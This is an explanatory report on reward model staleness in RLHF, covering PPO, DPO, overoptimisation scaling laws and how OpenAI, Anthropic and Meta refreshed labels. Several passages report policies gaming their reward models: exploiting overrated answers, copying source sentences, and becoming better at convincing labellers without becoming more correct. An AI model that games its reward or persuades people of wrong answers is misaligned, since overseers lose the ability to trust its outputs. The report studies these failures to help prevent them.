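# Reward model staleness and the upkeep cost of online RLHF

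## How does reinforcement learning from human feedback work, and what makes it online?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training a language model to give answers people prefer. Human labellers compare pairs of answers, a second model learns from their choices to score any answer, and further training then makes high-scoring answers more probable. Developers use RLHF because nobody can write a formula for most of what they want from a chatbot. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of humour, for which objective criteria are hard to set, though a reader can usually say which of two jokes is funnier. The method first became popular in simulated robotics and Atari games, and researchers later applied it to language models.

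The scoring model, or *reward model*, needs upkeep because it learns from answers that earlier versions of the language model wrote. As training changes the language model's answers, the reward model scores them less accurately. This loss of accuracy is called *staleness*. Developers counter it by buying new comparisons and retraining the reward model. The *upkeep cost* of RLHF includes recurring labeling, retraining, evaluation and waiting time. Researchers use "online" in two senses, and whether a developer faces this cost depends partly on which sense applies.

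### From two answers to a score

Researchers call the language model being trained the *policy*. It assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible answer y to a prompt x. The model generates an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. RLHF usually starts from a supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model, which has already learned to imitate example answers.

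OpenAI's InstructGPT became the standard example of the RLHF pipeline. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how about 40 contractors supplied the example answers and the comparisons. Suppose a prompt asks for an explanation of why the sky is blue that a child could follow. The policy produces answer A, which uses everyday words, and answer B, which includes a formula. A labeller picks A, and that choice is a *comparison*. To collect comparisons faster, OpenAI had labellers rank four to nine answers to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. It did this for 33,000 training prompts.

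The reward model is itself a language model, altered so that it outputs a single number r(x, y) for a prompt and an answer. (Anthropic's papers use the name *preference model*.) To turn scores into predictions about people, most work relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives the probability that a labeller prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ as

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

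The prediction depends only on the gap between the two scores. If A scores 1.4 and B scores 0.4, the gap is 1 and the model predicts that 73% of labellers would choose A. A gap of 0 means an even split, and a gap of 3 means 95% would choose A. Adding ten points to both scores would not change the prediction, so the scale has no natural zero. OpenAI shifted its scores so that the labellers' own example answers averaged 0. A probability suits the data better than a prediction of only the winner, because people disagree. The labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

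Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. With y_w for the preferred answer and y_l for the other, the loss to be minimised over the set of comparisons D is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\,\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

If the reward model scores the preferred answer one point higher than the other, the loss is 0.31. If it scores the preferred answer one point lower, the loss is 1.31 and the correction is larger. The formula does not constrain the scores of answers unlike those in D.

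### From scores to a new policy: PPO and the KL penalty

The next stage uses the reward model in place of the labellers. Early RLHF mostly used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a general reinforcement learning algorithm, to look for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \right].$$

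The first term rewards answers with high scores. The second penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference policy π_ref, normally the SFT model from which training began. The logarithm, averaged over the policy's own answers, is the KL divergence, which measures how far the answer probabilities have moved from their starting point. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. The notation y ∼ π under the expectation means that the answers are sampled from the current policy, so they change as training proceeds.

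In the blue-sky example, suppose the policy now writes a new answer, C, which the reward model scores at 2.0 and which has become 20 times as probable as it was under the SFT model. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used a fixed β of 0.05, which would make the KL penalty 0.05 × log 20, or about 0.15, and the net reward 1.85. PPO compares this with the reward predicted by another network, the critic. If the critic predicted 1.1, C did better than expected, so the update makes it more probable. In practice, PPO does this calculation token by token. It takes several such steps on each batch of answers, then discards the batch and samples another. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move the policy too far from the version that generated the batch, while the KL penalty limits drift from the SFT model over the whole run.

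InstructGPT's objective had one more term, which mixed in ordinary pretraining text to repair losses on standard language benchmarks.

The KL penalty directly affects staleness. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain that it keeps the policy near the answers on which the reward model is accurate, and also stops it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) likewise says the penalty keeps outputs close to the samples in the reward model's training data. If the penalty is too weak, the policy can suffer *overoptimisation*, training past the point where a higher score still means a better answer. The best weight for the penalty, β, depends on the reward model. In the *Unpacking DPO and PPO* experiments, runs with 70-billion-parameter reward models did better with β cut to 0.0325, which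 fits earlier evidence that better reward models are harder to overoptimise.

No labeller ever saw answer C. InstructGPT's PPO stage ran on 31,000 prompts without any human labels, and the reward model supplied every judgement.

### What DPO does with the same comparisons

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy on the comparisons themselves. It begins from a known result about the objective above. For any reward function r, the best possible policy is

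$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

which takes the reference policy and tilts it towards high-reward answers. Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and computing it would mean summing over every possible answer. Turning the equation around expresses the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

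The awkward constant depends on the prompt alone. Bradley-Terry uses only the gap between two answers to the same prompt, so the constant cancels. Putting what remains into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

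This is the same ranking loss as before, except that β times a log probability ratio replaces the reward model's score. At the first step the policy and the reference are identical, so both implicit scores are zero and the predicted preference for every pair is 50%. Each update then raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other, with more weight on pairs that the implicit scores rank incorrectly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

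In the blue-sky example, DPO makes A more probable relative to B and never generates C. It needs no separate reward model, no critic and no sampling during training. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) lists four models that PPO has to hold in memory together (policy, critic, reward model and reference); DPO needs only the policy and the reference. DPO still needs comparisons. The textbook procedure samples both answers from the reference policy and sends them to human labellers, though Rafailov and colleagues expected practitioners to reuse public datasets where they could. When the model behind such a dataset is unavailable, they first train a reference model on the preferred answers to narrow the gap between the dataset and the policy.

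DPO became popular partly because it needs less machinery, and a later section weighs that advantage against the saving in labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls DPO much cheaper than PPO but notes that its fixed dataset becomes stale as the policy changes.

### The algorithm and the age of the labels

Rejection sampling is a simpler way than PPO to improve a policy with a reward model. The policy writes several answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and developers train the policy on the best one with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. They can then repeat the cycle with the improved policy. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes the method as a stable baseline with few settings to tune, and notes that Meta used it for Llama 2. Rejection sampling needs no critic, but how well it picks the best answer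 depends on the reward model's accuracy.

None of these algorithms requires comparisons to be collected at a particular time. A developer can collect them once and train on that fixed set, which makes the procedure an *offline method* as far as labelling costs are concerned, or collect new ones in rounds. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (2024) formally describes each round: the developer samples two answers from the latest policy, obtains a preference between them, adds it to the dataset, retrains the reward model on everything collected so far, and retrains the policy against the new reward model. The resulting comparisons are *on-policy data*, meaning that their answers come from the current policy or a very recent version of it. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Gao, Song and colleagues, 2024) applies a stricter test, under which answers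 from the starting model count as off-policy as soon as training has changed the policy.

In the most online setups, comparisons arrive continuously. *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs* (2023) describes human feedback on every answer as the ideal form of RLHF, but usually infeasible because keeping people in the loop costs too much. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses another language model instead of people. At each training step, the policy writes two answers, the other model picks the better one, and a DPO-type loss updates the policy immediately.

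That makes DPO work with fresh data, while *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) does the reverse and runs PPO on a fixed set of comparisons. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained policies with one loss, a relative of DPO's, and changed only whether the answers came from a fixed dataset or the current policy.

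### Two meanings of "online"

Tang and colleagues call training online when the policy learns from answers it has just produced, as it always does in PPO. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) uses the term the same way, with the original RLHF as its example of online learning and DPO as its example of offline learning. Online training in this sense doesn't require new human judgements. Tang and colleagues stress that their online runs used a preference model trained on the same comparisons as the offline runs, so the online policies had no additional human information to learn from.

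Other researchers reserve "online" for methods that collect new preferences during training. Xiong and colleagues therefore write of "offline PPO", which would be a contradiction under the first usage, and *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* also classes its own PPO runs as offline. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no unified definition. They mention the argument that a static reward model cannot replace the real source of feedback, but for simplicity they call RLHF online and DPO offline.

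Whether each set-up below is online in the first sense depends on the middle column, and whether it is online in the second sense depends on the right-hand column.

| Training set-up | New answers from the policy? | New judgements from people or an outside model? |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on a fixed set of comparisons | No | No |
| PPO with a reward model trained once | Yes | No |
| DPO-type loss, with a fixed preference model ranking new answers (Tang and colleagues) | Yes | No |
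| DPO-type loss, with a separate language model ranking new answers (Guo and colleagues) | Yes | Yes |
| PPO with new labels and a retrained reward model each round | Yes | Yes |

Staleness depends on the right-hand column. PPO with a reward model trained once is online in the first sense, but its reward model becomes more stale throughout the run, and sampling more answers does not update it.

*Iterated RLHF* is a clearer name for RLHF done in several rounds, each with fresh comparisons. Anthropic calls its version "iterated online RLHF". Xiong and colleagues report that Anthropic and Meta typically ran these rounds about once a week, collecting preferences on each new model from paid workers. InstructGPT was only partly iterated. Ouyang and colleagues note that labelling, reward modelling and PPO can be repeated indefinitely on the current best policy, but most of their comparisons came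 from supervised models and only some from PPO-trained policies.

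## Why does a reward model lose accuracy as the policy improves?

A reward model can lose accuracy for three reasons as training changes the policy. First, the policy starts producing answers that are rare in the reward model's training comparisons. Second, optimisation favours answers that the reward model overrates. Third, better answers are harder to tell apart, even for people, so the labels become less reliable. Fresh comparisons improve coverage and expose overrated answers, but they do little for the third problem because labellers find the new pairs just as hard to judge.

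### Coverage: answers the comparisons barely contain

A kind of answer that is rare in the training comparisons has little influence on the reward model, even if the policy later produces it half the time. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, measure this mismatch with the chi-square divergence. If answers of type i have share q_i in the training data and share p_i in the policy's output, the divergence is

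$$\chi^2 = \sum_i \frac{p_i^2}{q_i} - 1.$$

Suppose there are only two types, and one grows from 1% of the training data to 50% of the policy's output. The divergence is then about 24. If that type had made up 10% of the training data, the divergence would be only 1.8. Tang, Chen and He split the divergence into a part for new prompts and a part for new answers. A reward model can therefore lose accuracy when users start to ask different things, even if the policy stays the same.

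In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) use answer length as an example. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model can learn that longer is always better. They had seen optimised policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

An illustration with invented numbers shows how this happens. Let the true quality of an answer of L words be

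$$q(L) = \frac{L}{100} - \left(\frac{L}{200}\right)^2.$$

Suppose an answer's quality rises to 1 at 200 words and falls back to 0 at 400. The old policy writes answers of 50 and 150 words, and the reward model can only fit a straight line.

| Answer length | True quality | Line fitted at 50 and 150 words | Line fitted at 200 and 400 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 0.44 | 0.44 | 1.75 |
| 150 words | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.25 |
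| 200 words | 1.00 | 1.19 | 1.00 |
| 400 words | 0.00 | 2.19 | 0.00 |

The first line fits the old policy's answers perfectly. It scores the 150-word answer 0.5 points above the 50-word answer, so it predicts that 62% of labellers will prefer the longer one, and 62% do. But it predicts a reward of 2.19 for a 400-word answer, whose true reward is 0. Given a 200-word and a 400-word answer, it predicts that 73% of labellers will choose the longer one, when only 27% would. A million more comparisons of 50-word and 150-word answers would not change the line, because it already fits them.

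In the last column, the developer retrains the straight-line model on new answers alone. The line then slopes downwards and rates a 50-word answer above a 150-word one, so a policy trained against it would shorten its answers too far. The developer therefore has to keep old comparisons in the dataset. Even with them, a straight line fits poorly because it cannot rise and then fall. A model whose slope can change at 200 words fits both shorter and longer answers well, but only if it trains on comparisons from both sides of that point.

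### Why unlimited labels from the old policy need not suffice

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) makes the same argument in general terms, describing overoptimisation as *covariate shift* under a *misspecified* model. Covariate shift means that the inputs (here, the answers) change while the rule connecting them to labels (here, people's preferences) stays the same. A model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters reproduces the true rule, as with the straight line above.

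Let θ° be the reward model parameters that fit human preferences best on the old policy's answers, and θ* those that fit best on the current policy's answers. With unlimited labels from the old policy, training converges to θ°. Measured on the current policy's answers, however, the loss satisfies

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{current}}(\theta^\circ) \;\ge\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{current}}(\theta^*),$$

because θ* is by definition the best fit there. The two sides are typically equal only before the first policy update. After that, PPO computes its updates from the wrong parameters, and even unlimited training may not reach the best policy.

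Even unlimited data from the old policy may not keep a reward model accurate as the policy improves. The data would include every possible answer, because a language model gives each one some probability above zero. But if the reward model cannot fit all of them, training sacrifices accuracy on rare answers for accuracy on common ones, and answers that were rare under the old policy may be common under the new one.

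The argument depends on the reward model being misspecified. If the reward model in the illustration could fit a parabola, and the old policy also wrote 100-word answers, then unlimited comparisons among the three lengths would determine the whole curve, including the zero at 400 words. Ackermann and colleagues assume that real reward models are misspecified but do not measure by how much, so it is unclear how well the argument applies to networks with billions of parameters. Still, even a flexible model has to extrapolate from a finite dataset. With the parabola, an error of 0.05 in the estimated quality at 100 words becomes an error of 1.75 at 400.

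They measured the loss of accuracy directly only in a small two-dimensional task, with a reward network of four hidden units. They drew pairs from the current policy and checked how often the reward model ranked them correctly. Accuracy fell quickly as the policy changed, and the true reward rose at first and then declined. In their language model experiments, they gave more weight to old comparisons whose answers the current policy was more likely to write. This produced better policies without new labels, which is indirect evidence that the policy's shift matters there too.

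### Selection: optimisation finds the overrated answers

A reward model also makes mistakes on familiar answers, and optimisation favours answers that the model scores too highly. Best-of-n sampling, which is rejection sampling without the fine-tuning step, shows this most clearly. All n answers come from the unchanged policy, but error usually inflates the highest score.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton model the score as true quality plus independent noise. If both follow a normal distribution and the noise averages zero, an answer that scores s points above average has an expected true quality of

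$$s \cdot \frac{\text{Var(quality)}}{\text{Var(quality)} + \text{Var(noise)}}$$

above average. When the two variances are equal, an answer that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better.

One test prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten samples, the highest-scoring answer was a sponge, at 0.23. With a hundred samples, it was a description of a tornado, at 0.90. A larger reward model that stood in for human judgement gave the sponge 0.48 and the tornado −0.34. With 30,000 samples, the highest-scoring answer was a pothole, which the larger model rated at 0.55. Results for single prompts are erratic, so the pattern is clear only in averages over many prompts.

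Noise of this simple kind slows improvement but cannot reverse it, because a higher score still means a better answer on average. Gao, Schulman and Hilton therefore attribute most of the eventual fall in quality to answers outside the reward model's training range, where the model has little data and training pushes the policy toward answers that the model overrates. In the length illustration, the policy moves to 400-word answers because the line overrates them. If the line had underrated them, the policy would have avoided that length and the error would have done less harm.

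Fresh comparisons help because labellers see the answers that the reward model overrates and reject them. The retrained reward model will have its own errors, and further optimisation will exploit them.

### How far optimisation can go before quality falls

Measuring true quality throughout training would take many human labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton simulated the labellers with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. They treated this "gold" model's scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one with the higher gold score, and they held out 10% of the pairs for testing. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, by best-of-n or by PPO, and recorded the gold reward throughout.

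The proxy's score kept rising while the gold reward rose and then fell. They measured the distance d that the policy had moved as the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold reward, with the starting policy at zero, followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The coefficient α describes the early gain and β the later decline, and each method has its own values for both. Each curve peaks where its slope is zero.

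| Method | Distance at the peak | Gold reward at the peak | Distance at which the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | α/2β | α²/4β | α/β |
| Reinforcement learning | e^(α/β − 1) | β e^(α/β − 1) | e^(α/β) |

Under Gao, Schulman and Hilton's formulas, best-of-n loses its whole gain at four times the KL divergence where that gain peaks, and reinforcement learning does so at about 7.4 times. They chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. They warn that the reinforcement learning formula probably fails when KL divergence is close to zero. Reinforcement learning also uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a given gain, so the same KL limit won't suit both.

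Policies could be optimised further against larger reward models before the gold reward began to fall. For reinforcement learning, α was almost the same at every reward model size, while β fell steadily as size increased. A modest fall in β moves the peak in gold reward a long way. Raising the ratio α/β from 3 to 4, for example, puts the peak 2.7 times further out. Policy size mattered much less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

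The KL penalty did not make the reward model more accurate in these experiments. It had the same effect on gold reward as stopping the run early, and the policy reached no higher gold reward at a given KL distance from the initial policy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton acknowledge that the result may depend on the training settings.

Proxy reward models of every size performed little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Above that threshold, more labels helped. Repeating the same labels helped much less than adding new ones. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons left the test loss at 0.684, compared with 0.686 after one pass and 0.693 for random guessing, while one pass over 8,000 comparisons reduced it to 0.655. Larger proxies needed about as many comparisons to pass the threshold as smaller ones, although this result contradicted some of OpenAI's other internal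 findings and may be specific to the set-up.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton found no clean formula for the effect of the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) give one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They found that the highest gold reward best-of-n could reach grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxy models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, drew every comparison from one fixed policy, and increased M from 600 to 300,000. Under their formula, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons adds slightly less gold reward than going from 3,000 to 30,000.

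Aouad and colleagues use a simplified model to explain why more comparisons bring diminishing returns. In it, a policy that learns only from M comparisons can do no better than pick the best answer in them, and the best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. For the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted almost as well as their formula, so the exact formula is less certain than the diminishing returns. They tested best-of-n and a mathematical approximation of reinforcement learning, without training a policy. They leave open how the curve changes when developers collect comparisons from each new policy.

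Gao, Schulman and Hilton did estimate the effect of new rounds. Suppose the policy covers the distance d in k equal steps, with a fresh reward model for each. If the coefficients stay constant and the distances add up, the gold reward becomes

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k).$$

Using k rounds adds βd log k, so two rounds gain 0.69βd over one, and four gain twice that. The α term stays the same, so new rounds do not remove the ordinary noise in the scores. The formula must fail for very large k, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton did not test it by running repeated rounds.

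### Close calls: when the labels themselves get worse

The gold model in these simulations always picks the answer it scores higher, but people sometimes pick the worse answer, more often when the two are close in quality. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 73% of labellers prefer an answer that is one point better, but only 55% prefer one that is 0.2 points better. Distinguishing 73% from an even split with reasonable confidence takes around 20 labels, while distinguishing 55% takes around 400. An improved policy writes fewer bad answers, so a larger share of its pairs may be close in quality.

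Aouad and colleagues also ran their experiment with labels drawn at random from the Bradley-Terry probabilities. Of the 300,000 labels, 33.6% favoured the answer with the lower gold score. Reward still grew with the number of comparisons in much the same way, though less regularly, and they suspect more labels are needed for the noise to average out.

Extra labels cannot average out a mistake that most labellers share. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues in which people rated a model's answers much more highly after RLHF, while the correctness of those answers stagnated or fell. The policy had become better at convincing people. New comparisons from the same labellers would contain the same mistake, and a reward model that fitted them perfectly would reproduce it. These labellers need more time, expertise or help to check the answers.

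Staleness is also hard to measure when answers are close in quality. *MetaRM* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) sampled two answers from the policy for each of 1,000 prompts and recorded the difference between their reward model scores. The spread of these differences narrowed as reinforcement learning went on, and the paper concluded that the reward model was losing its ability to distinguish answers. But the spread would also narrow if the policy's answers were becoming more alike, in which case similar scores would be correct. Only independent judgements of the same pairs could separate the two explanations.

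### Do large, general reward models still go stale?

Work from 2025 and 2026 suggests that better reward models tolerate more change in the policy but still lose accuracy on unfamiliar models and tasks. This only partly supports the objection that the account above describes small or old reward models, and that the training data of a large one, drawn from many models' answers, may already cover whatever a new policy will write.

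Some evidence favours the objection. *GRAM* (2025) introduces a general-purpose reward model that judges answers by generating text. When its developers ran PPO against it, the score from a separate oracle model rose with the reward, whereas PPO exploited the conventional reward models in the comparison.

In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) measured a judge's *calibration*, the match between its stated probabilities and actual frequencies, during training, which they say nobody had done before. Their judge has about 26 billion parameters and estimates the probability that a solution to a maths problem is correct. They calibrated it once, on 1,024 labelled answers from other models, and then froze it. Over 100 steps of reinforcement learning on a 1.7-billion-parameter policy, they compared the judge's estimates with the answer key on 25,600 new answers. The average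 calibration error was 0.074, and the gap between reward and truth did not widen. The policy improved as much as one trained on the answer key.

That test was easy in several respects. The run was short, the judge was about 15 times the size of the policy, and maths answers are either right or wrong. Agnihotri and Kapoor also work for the company that built the judge. When they trained only on problems that the policy mostly failed, the judge became overconfident. Its average estimate was 0.28, but the fraction of correct answers was 0.17.

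*Divergent Paths* (2026) isolates the effect of training-data coverage better than the other recent work. It tests a reward model that predicts whether an AI agent's attempt at a task will succeed, and measures accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a successful attempt scores higher than a failed one (0.5 is chance). On attempts by a model absent from the training data, AUROC averaged 0.795 when the data came from one other model and 0.835 when it came from two. It was about 0.86 when the data included the tested model, so adding the second model recovered more than half of the shortfall. The tasks were the same in each case, so the difference came from whose attempts the reward model had seen. On new tasks, AUROC fell further, to the level of an untrained encoder or below. The tested models had not been optimised against the reward model, so these figures exclude the effect of selection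 and may understate the loss of accuracy in reinforcement learning.

A high score on a public benchmark does not guarantee that a reward model will work well in RLHF. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that RLHF applies the reward model only to the current policy's answers, so accuracy on other models' answers can be misleading. *RewardBench 2* (2025) introduces one such benchmark and reports that high accuracy on it is necessary but not sufficient for good PPO results. The paper recommends that developers use a leading reward model's training recipe in their own set-up rather than download the finished model.

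Some developers now use the policy itself as the judge. According to Agnihotri and Kapoor, DeepSeek-V4 has no separate scalar reward model, and the policy scores answers against written criteria instead. Moonshot's Kimi K2 also critiques its own answers. Such a judge can change along with the policy, but it may share the policy's blind spots, and Agnihotri and Kapoor note that neither developer reports whether the judge's scores are calibrated. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) still treats overoptimisation as the normal result when a policy drifts from a fixed reward model's training data. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, advises developers to look for answers with unusually high rewards that independent checks do not support.

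## How did OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta keep their reward models current?

All three companies had labellers compare answers from newer policies, added the results to their older comparisons, and retrained the reward model on the combined set. OpenAI collected labels continuously during training in 2019 and switched to large batches in 2020. For InstructGPT, it collected relatively few labels on newer policies' answers. Anthropic updated its reward model and policy about once a week for roughly five weeks. Meta bought labels every week for 14 weeks and trained five successive versions of its policy. OpenAI and Anthropic each tested newer labels against the same number of older ones. The newer labels produced better policies except on OpenAI's simplest tasks, but both tests used very few training runs.

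### OpenAI in 2019: new labels during the PPO run

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on four tasks. Two were style tasks, continuing a passage from a book in a positive tone or with vivid physical description. The other two were summarising Reddit posts and news articles. Labellers hired through Scale AI, a data-labelling company, picked the best of four outputs each time.

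In the online runs, a schedule set how many labels had to be in before the policy wrote its nth training answer:

$$l(n) = N_r^0 + (N_r - N_r^0)\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{N_\pi}\right)^2\right).$$

Here N_r^0 is the number of labels collected before PPO starts, N_r is the total for the whole run, and N_π is the number of answers the policy generates during training, which was 2 million. The schedule puts most of the labelling early, with 19% of the additional labels due a tenth of the way through the run, 75% due by halfway, and only 1% added in the last tenth. If the labellers fell behind, PPO paused. To make pauses rarer, the system always kept at least 1,000 requests waiting with the labellers.

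Ziegler and colleagues trained the reward model once before PPO began and 19 more times during the run, each time after the same number of new labels. Labels arrived faster early on, so half of the retraining fell in about the first 29% of the run. Each time, they discarded the old reward model, started again from the original language model with a new final layer, and made one pass through every label collected so far. The policy continued training from where it was, now against the new reward model. In the offline case, all labels are collected before PPO begins (N_r^0 = N_r), so every label compares outputs of the original model and the reward model never changes.

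They then compared online and offline runs that used the same number of labels. For each task, three labellers judged the outputs for each of 1,024 passages or articles, and the majority decided.

| Task | Labels in each run | Online policy preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Positive tone | 5,000 | 50% |
| Vivid description | 5,000 | 52% |
| Reddit summaries | 60,000 | 64% |
| News summaries | 60,000 | 65% |

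Fresh labels made no clear difference to style but appeared to help with summaries. The paper's introduction gives a higher figure for Reddit, 71%. Ziegler and colleagues also noticed that the offline policy's summaries were often inaccurate. They suggest that style needed no fresh labels because it needed few labels of any kind. Policies trained with 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 labels did about equally well.

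The summarisation result is less certain than 1,024 articles would suggest, because training runs varied widely. On Reddit posts, the policy trained with 60,000 online labels beat the one trained with 30,000 only 40% of the time. Doubling the labels should not make a policy worse, so chance differences between runs can probably move such a figure by ten points or more. The 14- or 15-point advantage of online labels appeared on both datasets, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but repeated runs would have been stronger evidence. On news, the online policy also led by about three points on an automatic measure of overlap with human-written summaries, but Ziegler and colleagues warn that this gap may be largely noise.

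### Why OpenAI stopped collecting labels continuously

Continuous labelling was hard to run. Labelling, reward model training and PPO formed a single distributed system, so a bug in any part stopped the whole run. To find a fault, the researchers often had to separate the parts, test one offline, and then reconnect them.

Quality control suffered most. Scale tested its freelancers by mixing in questions on which several trusted labellers had agreed. Those questions used the original model's outputs, so as the policy's outputs changed, the check on labellers became stale along with the reward model. By the time the system identified a poor labeller, some of that person's labels might already have gone into the reward model. In an earlier design that asked for ratings from 1 to 10, labellers also adjusted their standards to the current policy's outputs. Comparisons avoid that drift because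 both answers come from the same moment in training.

Because of poor quality control, the summarisation policies learned to copy. The policy trained with 60,000 online labels copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones on 96% of Reddit posts, but they liked the article's first three sentences even more. The reward model had kept up with the labellers' judgements, but these weren't the judgements the researchers wanted. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labellers checked mainly for copying, a quick way to confirm that a summary is accurate, and they blame the online setting for their own failure to notice.

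In one run, a bug reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, so the policy learned to produce text that was fluent but that labellers disliked. Labellers had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the policy soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out when training had finished. They proposed letting any labeller stop a run.

They also tried to keep the reward model current without extra labels by making it and the policy a single network with two outputs, so that the reward model would benefit from what the policy learned. This failed because the policy trained on 2 million answers and the reward model on at most 60,000 labels. Keeping the reward model accurate in the shared network took many passes over the same labels, which made it overfit.

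Ziegler and colleagues concluded that developers should work in batches, holding the reward model fixed during each PPO run and collecting new labels between runs. The reward model becomes staler within each batch than it would under continuous labelling, but developers have time to check the labels and can test each part separately.

### OpenAI in 2020 and 2022: batches, then few refreshed labels

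In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues followed that plan with larger models, of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. They sent large batches of paired summaries to labellers and retrained on everything collected so far, ending with 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries. They describe this as a move to the "offline setting", but in this report's terms it is iterated RLHF, because new comparisons kept arriving from new policies. Only some of the data was on-policy, since the summaries in each batch came from the current policy, the initial policy, the human-written references and several baselines. They also say that they changed their data collection and training as the project went on, rather than repeating a fixed sequence of steps.

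Slower collection left time to train the labellers, answer their questions and check their work. In 2020, labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of a sample of pairs, and the researchers agreed with one another on 73%. In 2019, labellers and researchers had picked the same output out of four less than half the time, while two researchers did so about 60% of the time. Picking one of two is easier than picking one of four, so only the gap between labeller-researcher agreement and researcher-researcher agreement can be compared across the two years, and by 2020 it had closed.

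Stiennon and colleagues tested how far a policy could be optimised against an earlier version of their reward model before the scores became useless. They trained a range of policies with weaker and weaker KL penalties and asked labellers to compare the results with the reference summaries. The summaries improved at first but became worse with further optimisation, and eventually the reward model's predictions were anti-correlated with what labellers preferred. Labellers judged these summaries, whereas the overoptimisation curves described earlier used a larger reward model as the judge.

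The study also shows how a fixed scorer can lose its value. ROUGE is a formula that scores a summary by the words it shares with a reference summary. It agreed with labellers on about 57% of pairs from the supervised models, but on only about 50% of pairs from policies trained with human feedback, which is the level of chance. The learned reward models still agreed with labellers on 62% of those later pairs. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model also carried over to news summaries, although it was trained only on Reddit summaries. It agreed with labellers on 66.5% of news summary pairs, while labellers agreed with one another on 66.9%. These results don't show how much the later batches of labels contributed, because the experiment has no reward model trained on the same number of early labels.

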